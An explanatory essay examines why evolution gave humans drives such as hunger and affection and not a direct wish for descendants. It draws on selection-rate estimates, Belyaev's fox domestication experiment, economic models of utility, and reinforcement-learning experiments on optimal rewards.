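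Selection often doesn't favour the same variant for long. One variant of the gene TYK2, which raises the risk of tuberculosis, rose from almost zero to a frequency of 9% between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to 3%. Akbari and colleagues point out that if hundreds of variants had kept advantages of 0.5% or more for tens of thousands of years, human populations should differ completely at many places in the genome, but they do so at only a handful. Either selection has repeatedly changed direction or the period since farming began has been unusual. Both possibilities make the figures in the table less reassuring, because a variant with an advantage of 0.2% needs to keep it for 11,000 generations. Ancient DNA also can't show what happened when brains were growing fastest. David Reich, one of the study's leaders, acknowledges in The Debrief's *10000 years of human evolution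 reveals natural selection is accelerating* that it can't reach the period from one to two million years ago.

### Foxes bred for tameness

Human DNA gives only indirect evidence about motives, but a Siberian breeding experiment shows directly how fast selection can change what an animal finds attractive or frightening. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began it in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who later led the project, described its first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The team tested how each pup reacted to a human hand and bred only the tamest, typically 4 or 5% of the males and 20% of the females. The foxes received no training and had little contact with people.

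By the sixth generation, some fox pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, and the team had to invent a new category for them, the "domesticated elite". They made up 2% of the foxes at that stage, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that the share reached 18% in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70–80% after 30 to 35 generations.

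These figures allow a rough check on the breeder's equation. Choosing the top 5% of males and 20% of females gives a selection differential of about 1.7 standard deviations, about 17 times that in the human example. Trut and her colleagues estimated that genes explained about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reaction to people. Multiplying the two gives a predicted change of 0.6 standard deviations per generation. If tameness follows a bell curve and elite foxes are those above a fixed point on it, the rise in their share from 2% to about 75% means that average tameness shifted by 2.7 standard deviations in about 27 generations, or only 0.1 per generation.

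So the equation predicted change about six times faster than the foxes actually changed. Perhaps the tests were too crude to pick out exactly the tamest animals, or perhaps selection used up some of the variation. If the human estimate is off by the same factor, the change would take 300 generations instead of 50, which is still only about 8,000 years.

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Lord, Larson and colleagues trace Belyaev's foxes to farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Belyaev chose unusually calm foxes from the descendants of this stock. Lord and colleagues conclude that he was selecting among genetic differences that already existed, which explains why behaviour changed so quickly. Belyaev's team had much less success with wild river otters, few of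 which would breed in captivity.

Lord and colleagues also dispute the more famous claim that selecting for tameness produced floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats. They found that several of these traits were present in Canada long before the experiment. Other researchers have defended the original claim, as *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* recounts, but the argument about ears and tails has little bearing on human drives. The point about existing variation matters more, because forty years of breeding show how fast selection can work when the necessary variation already exists, but not how long that variation takes to appear.

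Ordinary fox pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, while pups bred for tameness begin at nine weeks or later. Their stress hormones also rise later. The delay gives them more time to form bonds with people. Selection gave these foxes a new object of affection by changing the timing of a bonding process they already had, and that object, the keeper, is something they can see and smell.

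### When several parts have to work together

Lactase persistence and tameness in foxes are adjustments to existing mechanisms. A mechanism made of several new parts may take much longer to evolve, because natural selection cannot favour a part for what it will do later. Each step has to be useful, or at least harmless, when it appears.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with two genes. Gene A is useful by itself, while gene B gives an advantage of 5%, but only to animals that also have A. When only 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is just 0.05%, and a new copy of B has about one chance in a thousand of spreading. So B usually can't spread until A is common, and a third gene that depends on both usually can't spread until B is common too. Yudkowsky allows about a thousand generations for each step and concludes that a new complex adaptation takes several million years.

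His own numbers allow for a smaller one. If each step takes a thousand generations, or 27,000 years, then 300,000 years is long enough for about eleven steps in sequence, and 50,000 years for only about two. The steps can also overlap, because B already has an average advantage of 2.5% once half the population has A. Parts that are useful on their own can all spread at the same time, because sexual reproduction combines variants that arose in different families.

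Steps that bring no advantage are far slower. According to Discover's *my fixations*, a new variant with no effect on reproduction has a 1 in 2N chance of taking over by luck, and those that succeed take about 4N generations. With an N of 10,000, the chance is one in 20,000 and the takeover lasts about a million years. A population can sometimes avoid this delay if the neutral variant happens to be common already. A variant that does real harm will usually disappear however long the population waits.

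A forager's brain might need two new parts to turn her fondness for babies into a desire for grandchildren as such. One would pick out the thought of grandchildren from everything else she has learned, and the other would connect that thought to reward. If the connection evolved first, it might reward some useless thought and leave her worse off, while the part that picks out the thought would do nothing until the connection appeared. Genes may not be able to build either part, but if they have to build both before either is useful, extra generations help much less than the spread-time formula suggests.

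Some of the parts may already exist. Many people are delighted to hear that they are going to be grandparents, months before there is a baby to see or hold. If people differ in how much this prospect moves them, and the difference is partly heritable, selection could strengthen the feeling much as Belyaev's team strengthened tameness.

### How much information selection can add

There may also be a limit on how much selection can build per generation, even when every step is useful. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) worked out such a limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure the information selection adds by how far it shifts the likely outcome of evolution from what mutation and chance alone would produce. Selection adds two bits if it guarantees one of the four possible letters at a place in the DNA, and a fraction of a bit if it only makes that letter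 somewhat more likely.

Hledík and colleagues prove that a sexually reproducing population cannot gain more than 2NC bits of information in one generation. N is the population size, and C, the cost of selection, measures how unequal individuals' expected numbers of offspring are. With an N of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. A million generations at that rate could specify 10% of the human genome, but they think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection is strong and inefficient and some reverses earlier gains.

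Older theories set a limit about N times lower. Over 11,000 generations, that would allow only a few hundred bits for all changes to the human body and brain, and lack of time would be a very good explanation for why no new goal evolved. The new limit allows 6.6 million bits over the same period.

The older limits differ from the newer one because they were in effect based on strong selection, which uses reproductive differences wastefully. In the extreme case, only the carriers of a variant reproduce, and it takes over in a single generation. Most of the difference in reproduction then goes into making the variant spread faster rather than making it more likely to eventually take over. Weak selection on many genes can add up to N times as much information with the same total reproductive differences. Akbari and colleagues' scores for mental traits seem to have changed in roughly this way,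 through slight shifts at hundreds of places in the genome.

Nobody knows how many bits a new human goal would require. Most of the available information presumably went into things like disease resistance and diet, but even 1% of the upper limit would be 66,000 bits, about three pages of plain text. That could cover a fair amount of rewiring, so a shortage of capacity is not a convincing explanation for why people kept their old drives. However, the calculation does not show that evolution could have reached a new goal through a series of useful steps.

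### Where lack of time works as an explanation

Lack of time is a poor explanation for how strong people's existing drives are. If ancestors who cared more about babies and less about status had consistently left more descendants, a few hundred generations would probably have been enough to noticeably shift the balance. The same is true of the pleasure people take in the thought of grandchildren, provided that it varied and the variation was partly heritable. If selection did not strengthen these feelings, the more likely reasons are that stronger feelings gave no consistent advantage or that there was too little heritable variation.

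Lack of time is a better explanation where a change depended on a rare new mutation with a small benefit. A new variant with a 0.1% advantage would not spread through the whole population even in 300,000 years, and most such variants would vanish within a few generations. If people have been able to reason about their descendants for only 50,000 years, the time is borderline even for a variant with a 1% advantage.

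A mechanism with several new parts might also have needed more time than there was, particularly if it required many steps that each depended on the one before. But if the early steps were harmful, ten times as many generations would probably have produced the same result, so it would be misleading to blame the shortage of generations. All of these estimates depend on s, so 11,000 generations could be ample or far too few, depending on how many more surviving children a person with the new goal would have raised.

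## Would wanting descendants have left more descendants?

A person who could plan and wanted many descendants would leave more of them than a person who wanted food and company only if she could tell which actions lead to that result. If people could tell, a gene variant that moved them towards that goal would have had a real advantage, and perhaps time to spread. Several economists have worked out that a person's judgement would have to be very good before she could do without the pleasures of food and sex.

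### Pleasure as a correction for mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reduce the problem to a single decision. A forager can accept or refuse an option, such as climbing a tree to eat its figs. Her chance of success, meaning that she lives to reproduce, is p if she accepts and q if she refuses. Success gives her 1 unit of satisfaction and failure gives her none. Eating also gives her y units, whatever happens afterwards. If y is zero, her only goal is to reproduce, and she eats only because she thinks it will help.

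She doesn't know p and q, so she has to use estimates of them, p′ and q′. Accepting is worth p′ + y to her and refusing is worth q′. If δ is the gain she expects from accepting, p′ − q′, her rule is:

accept when y + δ > 0

The choice that is best for her reproduction depends on the true gain, Δ = p − q:

accepting is correct when Δ > 0

If her estimates are always accurate, δ equals Δ and the two rules are identical when y = 0, so pleasure in eating could not improve her choices.

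Now suppose that she meets three situations equally often and is too pessimistic about eating in all of them.

| True gain from eating (Δ) | Her estimate (δ) | With y = 0 | With y = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.02 | eats, correctly | eats, correctly |
| +0.05 | −0.03 | refuses, wrongly | eats, correctly |
| −0.10 | −0.12 | refuses, correctly | refuses, correctly |

Without the pleasure, her meals raise her chance of success by an average of 3.3 percentage points. With it, the average is 5 points, although she understands no more than before. The pleasure only has to be large enough to make her eat in the second situation and small enough to let her refuse in the third. It doesn't equal her error in any of the three situations (the error is 0.08 in the first two and 0.02 in the third).

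If her estimates become accurate, a strong appetite can do harm. With y = 0.12 she still eats in the first two situations, but in the third, −0.10 + 0.12 is above zero, so she eats there too. The average gain falls to 1.7 points. With no pleasure, she would choose correctly every time.

A real forager meets far more than three situations, so Samuelson and Swinkels look for the best y across all of them. She is exactly undecided when δ = −y. If eating would have helped her on average on those occasions, a little more pleasure would lead to more good meals than bad ones. If eating would have hurt her on average, a little less pleasure would be better. The best y is therefore the one at which the true gain averages zero whenever she is undecided:

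average of Δ when δ = −y is 0

Samuelson and Swinkels assume that true gains rise with the agent's estimates, or at least do not fall. For y = 0 to be best, the true gain has to average zero whenever she thinks the options are equally good. That holds if she processes her information flawlessly. It could also hold if her errors happened to cancel at exactly that point, but this would be a coincidence. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore say that y = 0 is best if, and "generically" only if, she processes information flawlessly.

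An agent can process information perfectly without knowing everything. A forager who has heard only a vague rumour of a leopard can still give the rumour exactly the weight it deserves. She will sometimes be wrong, but no fixed amount of pleasure would improve her choices on average. Pleasure can help when she can't tell how far to trust each kind of information. In one of the paper's examples, the agent knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true q is always one third, but her estimate of it is a random number. The best y is then also one third. It raises her chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%, which is less than half the gain from full knowledge, which would raise it to 55.6%.

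### Where a drive can weaken

Some estimates are more informative than others. Suppose the true gain is on average a + bδ, where b is how much the true gain changes with her estimate. The best y is a/b. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.5, y should be 0.1. If b is 0.1, because her estimates are little better than guesses, y should be 0.5. When b is close to zero, the pleasure or discomfort should be strong enough to override almost any opinion. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds, presumably because their ancestors rarely had reliable information in favour of not blinking.

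So a drive can weaken where understanding is reliable. In another example, accepting succeeds half the time on average and refusing succeeds one time in six. If the agent's estimates of both are worthless, she should always accept, which requires a y of at least 1. As her estimate of p becomes more reliable, the best y falls, reaching two thirds when that estimate is always exact. It stays above zero because her estimate of q is still worthless. The pattern has exceptions because errors matter only when she is nearly undecided. Samuelson and Swinkels construct a case in which the agent needs a drive where her information is relatively good but not where it is worse.

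The argument suggests which steps towards having grandchildren need their own drives. If people enjoy sex and know that courtship leads to it, they don't also need to enjoy courtship. They do need a drive for sex, because its consequences are much harder to judge. A random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth only about 2% of the time, and the chance depends on things like age and health that people can assess only roughly. So in the model, selection favours a mind that pursues pleasures and plans how to get them, roughly the kind humans have.

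It also offers a reason why cues affect the strength of a desire. A hunter may know a good deal about the dangers of today's hunt but much less about whether there will be a famine next year, even after a long run of good years. Her doubts about hunting should therefore carry more weight than her doubts about eating meat already in front of her, so a single fixed pleasure in meat can't suit both decisions. Discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten can solve the problem because it operates only when the food is there. In one worked case, the best design gives eating a bonus of one eighth when food is out of sight and three eighths when it is in view.

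### Too few births to learn from

A person who wanted descendants might try to notice which habits led to more surviving children and keep those habits. Robson (2001) points out in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that one person would have too few children to learn much this way.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a simple example. Option A yields two offspring with probability two thirds and one otherwise. Option B yields two with probability one third and one otherwise. Someone who doesn't know which is better tries each once, then commits to whichever gave more, or tosses a coin if they tied. She will commit to B, the worse option, one time in three. Someone born with a preference for A always chooses A. The option she chooses yields 1.67 offspring on average, compared with 1.56 for the person who has to experiment, a difference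 of about 7%.

More trials would improve her choice only slowly. If she tried each option five times before deciding, she would still choose wrongly about 14% of the time, and by then she would have had about fifteen children. She eats every day, so satisfaction from meals gives her much more frequent feedback. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, shows that individuals can adapt rapidly to unfamiliar gambles if their satisfaction follows the rate at which consumption produces expected offspring. They need only alternate between two options until the running totals of satisfaction are far enough apart, then stay with the option with the higher total. Their satisfaction reflects the births and deaths of a great many ancestors.

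This is a strong argument against learning from one's own births alone, but a forager with language has other sources of information. She can watch her neighbours, ask her grandmother or notice that a child is getting thin. If she wants grandchildren and knows that thin children often die, she can work out that she needs to feed hers well without first losing several. But a community can pool its experience and still be badly wrong. Mothers in many societies have thrown away colostrum, the antibody-rich milk of the first days, because they believed it was bad for the baby. They wanted their babies to live, and a stronger wish for descendants might only have made them more careful to discard it.

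### What evolution "knows" and what a person knows

Inherited drives have the opposite weakness, since they contain no information about which tree has fruit this week. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask how an animal could best combine the two kinds of information. They use what "Nature" knows as shorthand for the information selection has built into inherited tastes, such as a liking for fat, while the environment stayed the same. The individual knows about local conditions, which may never have occurred before.

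In their simplest model, a person chooses an amount x and does best when it matches some unknown right amount. Ancestral experience points to s, her own observations point to t, and λ is the precision of the ancestral information as a share of the total. The best choice is then:

x = λs + (1 − λ)t

Suppose x is how much fat to eat, in arbitrary units, with s = 10 and t = 4. If λ is 0.8, she should eat 8.8 units. If her own observations are the better guide and λ is 0.2, she should eat 5.2. She can make the right choice without knowing s, provided she dislikes departing from it and this dislike has the right strength relative to her wish for offspring. Rayo and Robson show that the relative weight should be λ/(1 − λ), which is 4 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

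They illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. The hiker worries more about polar bears than rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous in total because she has to cross so many. A fixed fear of large carnivores works well because there is hardly ever a good reason to approach one. But she often has good reason to cross a river, and she can judge whether to do so by looking at the depth and current that day.

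Rayo and Robson accept that a person with both kinds of information could do perfectly well by wanting only offspring. They consider this design unrealistic because people aren't born with the ancestral information. For example, nobody is born knowing that a mate's immune genes affect their children's health, though some evidence suggests that people prefer the smell of mates with compatible immune systems.

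However, the agents in both models also want reproductive success for its own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels give success a value of 1 and then ask how much pleasure to add. Rayo and Robson's agent cares about both the number of her offspring and the action itself. In both models, dropping the reproductive goal makes sense only if the individual's own information is almost worthless. That happens as b approaches zero in the first model and as λ approaches 1 in the second, where the drive increasingly outweighs the wish for offspring. So the models explain why people enjoy food and sex much better than they explain why the wish for descendants is so weak. To explain that as well, we would have to assume that our ancestors' judgements about what would bring them more grandchildren were close to useless, or that wanting grandchildren had some further disadvantage.

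### The cost of working it out

One such drawback is the calculation required. A forager who considers three options a day would have to compare about 200 trillion sequences to plan a month completely, and grandchildren are decades away. Robson compares her problem to Deep Blue's, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could not follow most lines of play to checkmate, so it looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by things like the pieces left on the board. Records of many complete games can show how much each piece tends to contribute to winning. Hunger and affection may similarly give a value to being well fed or well liked, so the forager doesn't have to work out what happens next.

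Errors also accumulate along a chain of reasoning. If there are ten steps between eating a fig and having a grandchild, and the forager has a 90% chance of being right about each, she has only about a 35% chance of being right about all ten. If she wants the fig for its own sake, she doesn't need to reason about the other nine steps.

The feeling of reward may also be too coarse for such a distant goal. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) assumes that pleasure has an upper limit because it depends on physical processes in the brain, and that people often choose wrongly when two pleasures are very close. Selection therefore favours large differences in pleasure between the options people face most often. Suppose the whole range from misery to bliss had to represent zero to ten grandchildren. A meal that added a thousandth of a grandchild would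 change the forager's feelings by one ten-thousandth of the range, and she might hardly notice. If hunger has its own scale, the same meal can change her feelings much more.

There is some evidence that people choose badly when their feelings don't support their reasoning. Robson describes an experiment by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues in which people drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid well but occasionally produced huge losses, so they lost money overall. Healthy participants became uneasy about these decks, as measured by the sweat on their skin, and began to avoid them before they could explain why. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes showed no such unease and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood the problem. But these patients are an imperfect model of a person with a strong desire for grandchildren, because she would have feelings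 about her conclusions.

Somebody who wanted grandchildren could also save effort by turning her conclusions into habits. She could decide once to stay well fed and keep on good terms with her relatives, just as somebody saving for a house doesn't recalculate the mortgage every time she buys bread. This would spare her most of the calculation, though she could still choose the wrong habits. In daily life she would then behave much like somebody who simply enjoyed food and company.

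### Objections to the economic models

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher Jack Vromen argues that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced problems like his repeated gambles. Vromen also argues that Robson's rule is less simple than it looks, because keeping running totals over many trials takes a good memory, and that Robson therefore assumes abilities he ought to explain.

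Vromen also objects that Robson often compares flexible people who have preferences with automata whose genes fix their choices. Robson argues, for example, that with twenty foods, a person with preferences would require only twenty built-in values, while an automaton would require 190 built-in choices, one for every pair. Vromen sees no reason to think built-in responses work by pairs, and no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with such automata. Even if people with ordinary drives would outcompete automata, that doesn't show they would outcompete people who wanted descendants.

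Vromen also objects that Robson counts the burden of having the ability to compare options but neglects the effort of using it each time. Counting that effort would make an explicit reproductive goal look worse, since a person who derived every choice from it would have to deliberate at least as much as anyone else. Vromen favours a different design, in which specialised mental mechanisms each deal with a recurring problem, such as spotting cheats. Desires and beliefs are mixed together in this design, and neither is a fixed input to the other.

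Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept the main idea of Samuelson and Swinkels's model but think its agent is too limited. She has no memory and judges each situation only from what she perceives at the time, which Korb and Brumley consider absurd for an evolved animal. The model also measures her success only by her own reproduction, leaving out what she does for relatives. This omission seems repairable, because p and q could measure effects on inclusive fitness without changing the algebra. Adding memory would make more difference. It would improve her estimates of where figs grow much more than her estimates of how figs affect her grandchildren, so the errors would shrink most where feedback is quick.

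A more basic limitation is that nobody can measure δ for people who lived 100,000 years ago. The models show that drives would help anyone whose estimates were off in certain ways, but not how far off our ancestors' estimates were. So we can't use them to calculate the selection coefficient of a stronger wish for descendants.

### Trust, secrecy and persuasion

The forager also has to deal with other people. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can be useful because they make commitments credible. Suppose a rival could steal ten days' food from her, and fighting to recover it would harm her as much as losing fifteen days' food. If she always does what is best for her from that moment on, she will let him keep it, and a rival who knows this will steal. But if she is known to fly into a rage, he may leave her food alone, and then she won't have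 to fight.

Frank applied the same reasoning to love. A pregnant woman needs a partner who will stay. A man who stays only because she is currently his best route to many descendants might leave if a healthier woman joins the camp. A man who loves her in particular is a safer choice, so he may find a partner more easily and end up with more children. This works only if she can tell the two men apart. Frank thought she could, because facial expressions and other signs of emotion are hard enough to fake.

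A far-sighted man who wanted descendants might keep his promises to protect his reputation. He would have this reason only if others would find out about a broken promise and he still needed their good opinion. Frank's argument is strongest where neither is true. But it doesn't explain hunger or a liking for sweetness, which don't reassure anybody. In many societies, wanting a large family makes somebody a more attractive spouse, so an open wish for descendants doesn't necessarily put people off. But it would worry a partner if it outranked every loyalty.

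The biologist Richard Alexander, writing from the 1970s onwards, argued that people benefit from hiding reproductive motives even from themselves. Someone who knows he is generous only for the sake of his descendants has to hide this from his friends, and he may give himself away. He avoids that risk if he sincerely believes he is just being kind. This may well explain why people are reluctant to describe their friendships and marriages in such terms. But a hidden goal would still affect what people did, especially in private. Anonymous sperm donation poses very little risk to a man's reputation, yet men don't compete to donate. People also state plenty of reproductive wishes openly, such as a mother's hope for grandchildren. Secrecy therefore better explains why people would fail to notice such a goal than why they would lack it.

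A goal that depends on beliefs also lets other people manipulate whoever holds it. Consider a mother with two grown daughters. She is equally related to all her grandchildren, so she gains if one daughter gives up a child and this lets the other raise 1.5 more. By Hamilton's rule, though, the first daughter gains only if her sister raises more than two. If the daughter cared only about inclusive fitness and trusted her mother, the mother could persuade her by claiming that her sister would raise three more. A chief could do the same by promising many descendants to anyone who gave him meat. Talk is much less likely to remove the daughter's hunger or her attachment to a baby she is already nursing.

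Drives that depend on cues are open to deception too. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has thrown the warbler's eggs out of the nest, and a neighbour's lie can weaken a father's attachment to his child. The manipulation argument works only if our ancestors could lie about reproductive consequences more easily than they could fake the cues. That seems likely for distant consequences, because a false promise about grandchildren takes decades to disprove, but nobody has measured it.

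### Would a count of grandchildren have worked better?

*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, a forum post about training AI systems, argues that evolution could not make people value genetic fitness because early humans had no concept of it. A commenter replies that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours', and that this count is a very good proxy for inclusive fitness. People instead have a mixture of motives, including comfort, curiosity, competition and status, and these usually outweigh the ones to do with children. The commenter thinks that replacing the whole mixture with a simple desire for more grandchildren would raise a person's fitness today, and probably would have done so in the ancestral environment.

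The author replies that a wish for surviving grandchildren is still a proxy, and that evolution probably did give people some of that wish. The commenter partly agrees, but reports feeling a little happier at the thought of a couple of grandchildren than of none, and worse at the thought of a hundred. One modern person's introspection is weak evidence about human nature, though many readers will probably recognise the feeling.

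The commenter is right that ignorance of genetics doesn't explain much, because a forager could understand what a grandchild is. The claim about the present is also plausible, but the claim about the past is harder to defend, because the distracting motives look much less wasteful then. Wanting comfort kept people out of the cold, curiosity led them to new food, and seeking status could bring allies and mates. Somebody who gave up all these motives and aimed only at having more grandchildren would have had to work out by reasoning why comfort, new food and status were worth having, and would have done worse whenever she got it wrong. The commenter acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that the thinking may not have been worth the time, or that early humans may not have been capable of such long-term planning.

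A more modest change would avoid most of these problems. A person could feel hunger, lust and affection as strongly as before but also care more about grandchildren. She would follow the older drives unless they gave no clear guidance. In choosing between two suitors for her daughter, for example, she would pick the one more likely to give her healthy grandchildren. In both Samuelson and Swinkels's model and Rayo and Robson's, selection favours a mixture of this kind, provided that her judgement is better than chance. None of the arguments about calculation, trust or manipulation shows that a moderate wish for grandchildren would have been harmful. If a stronger wish for them didn't evolve, the reason may be that it would have made little difference to what people did.

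### When two designs choose alike

Selection acts on what animals do and on the resources they use to do it. In the table above, the forager with poor estimates and a pleasure of 0.05 makes the same choices as a forager with perfect estimates who wants only descendants. If foragers only ever faced those three situations, and both minds used the same resources, the two foragers would leave the same number of descendants on average, and only chance would decide which kind became common. Rayo and Robson make the same point about hunter-gatherers, arguing that if a built-in taste already produced the best available choices, there was "no selection pressure for modification", and people may have tastes rather than inborn knowledge by historical accident.

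This also limits how far better understanding would weaken an old drive. If the forager's estimates became perfect while her pleasure stayed at 0.05, she would still choose correctly in all three situations. With a wider range of situations she would make some mistakes, but only where the true loss was less than 0.05. If Δ were spread evenly over a range one unit wide, she would make a mistake 5% of the time and lose an average of 0.025 per mistake, or about an eighth of a percentage point per decision. Halving the pleasure would cut that loss to a quarter. Selection against a surplus drive therefore gets weaker as the drive gets closer to the ideal strength.

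Similarly, a forager did not need a stronger wish for grandchildren to eat when she was hungry or to protect a baby she loved. Tsimane women tend to have more children than they say they want, so a stronger desire for a large family might not have added many births where contraception was scarce. Wanting grandchildren would have mattered most in decisions where other drives gave weak or conflicting guidance, such as whom a daughter should marry or whether to move to another camp.

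If the wish for descendants led one in a hundred of the foragers who had it to raise 2% more surviving children and made no difference to the rest, their average advantage would be 0.02%. A new genetic variant with that advantage would take about 100,000 generations, or 2.7 million years, to spread. If the extra planning and worry reduced its carriers' surviving children by even one in 2,000, the variant would become rarer.

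## Do simulated agents do better when rewarded for fitness itself?

The economic models include an assumption about how inaccurate a forager's judgement is. In a computer simulation, an agent makes mistakes as it learns, so they don't have to be assumed. Programmers can give copies of the same agent different rewards and compare their scores on a separate measure that stands in for fitness. In several of these experiments, agents do badly when fitness itself is their only reward. In one of them, the disadvantage disappears once the agent can plan far enough ahead.

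### Separating fitness from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. It gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run.

Programmers usually make the reward a direct measure of what they want the agent to achieve. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the two as separate. The agent learns from its reward, and the experimenter judges its whole life by a fitness score. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out the resulting problem, now known as the optimal reward problem, roughly as follows:

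r* = arg max (over r in R) of E[F(h)], where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

R is the set of candidate reward functions, each of which turns the agent's situation into a number. M is an environment drawn from a distribution P, and h is the life history of agent A when it learns from reward r in that environment. F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The optimal reward, r*, is the candidate with the highest average fitness. To find it, an experimenter can let agents learn from each candidate in many environments and see which candidate produces the fittest agents on average.

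R also contains the fitness-based reward, which is given exactly when the agent's fitness goes up, so the optimal reward can't do worse than the fitness-based one in any experiment. The interesting results are how much better it does and what it rewards.

### A grid with food and water

In the hungry–thirsty experiment, the agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. At the start of each life, the program puts food in one corner and water in another, and they stay there. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. A life lasts 75,000 steps.

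Each reward function consists of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for every combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them, and this was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. That row penalises thirst, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Many reward functions beat the best fitness-based one, and all of them penalised thirst. Singh and colleagues show the margin in a graph without giving a number, but the difference was consistent and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001).

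An agent rewarded only for eating has to learn the value of drinking through the meals that follow. The food is at least five moves from the water, and the chance of going five steps without becoming thirsty again is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Drinking when thirsty therefore often leads to no meal. When the reward penalises thirst, drinking raises the agent's reward immediately.

The penalty has to be about the right size. The best one was 0.04, the difference between the two numbers in the top row. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps on average, so it avoids roughly 0.4 in penalties, slightly less than the reward for a meal when the agent isn't thirsty. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents ate too little. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which used the task in a study of 11 people, notes that practitioners have struggled to write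 good rewards for it.

Two fitness-based rewards can agree on what is best and still differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. One that was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise did very poorly. The best fitness-based reward did much better, although both favour lives with more meals and so rank all possible lives in the same order. Singh and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in exploration. The agent starts with estimates near zero for every action. If each hungry step brings a small penalty, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it tries those next.

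These agents can learn only from their own experience, whereas someone could tell a human forager that thirst would stop her from eating. So the experiment probably exaggerates how much a person would need the drive. But the experiment also makes fitness unusually easy to learn about, because fitness goes up with every meal rather than with the occasional birth.

### Empty boxes and hidden worms

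In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, the same grid has two boxes instead of food and water. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it in the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent can't gain any fitness during that time.

The search covered 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version penalised a hungry step by 0.05, but by only 0.01 if a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and they could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward began to learn about the boxes only once the food appeared. Opening empty boxes looks a lot like play, and the result suggests why selection might favour curiosity in young animals. However, this practice was useful only because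 the experimenters designed a world where food would eventually appear.

The largest differences came from a task in which the agent hunts worms. It lives on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which always has a worm at its end. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see a worm only from the same square. Unlike the agents in the other two experiments, it builds a model of what each action leads to and plans with it. But it doesn't remember where it has already looked, so it keeps expecting food where it has found it before.

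*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) repeated the task in runs of 200,000 steps. It also tested an agent that tracks which corridors it has visited since its last meal. The table shows worms eaten per 10,000 steps.

| Agent | Singh and colleagues | Sorg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating worms | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Acts at random | 60.5 | 60 |
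| Best reward found | 408.7 | 745 |
| Keeps track of corridors visited | not tested | 1,153 |

The agent with the fitness-based reward usually got stuck, and did far worse than an agent that wandered at random. The best reward gave a weight of only 0.147 to eating, but 0.989 to actions that the agent had not taken recently in the same place. This kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor. But the agent that kept track of its visits did even better, so the reward for novelty only partly made up for the lack of such a record.

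In all three tasks, the best reward also kept the fitness-based reward for eating and added something to it, much as the economic models favour a mixture of drives and a wish for offspring. These results help explain why an animal might enjoy exploring, but not why it would lack a desire for what counts as fitness.

### What happens when the agent can plan further

Sorg and colleagues also tested directly whether better planning removes the need for other rewards. They used the same three corridors but let the agent see the worm from anywhere. They limited how many steps ahead the agent could plan, from none to nine, and searched for the best reward at each limit. From the worst position, the agent has to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. With a lower limit, an agent rewarded only for eating may foresee no reward, in which case it moves at random.

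When the agent did no planning, it acted at random, so the choice of reward made no difference. At intermediate planning limits, the best reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as letting the agent look two steps further ahead. Once the agent could look eight steps ahead, the advantage disappeared, because rewarding it only for eating already produced the best possible behaviour.

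*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) states the general result that an agent with no limitations relative to its environment does no better with another reward than with the designer's own. Samuelson and Swinkels's model implies the same.

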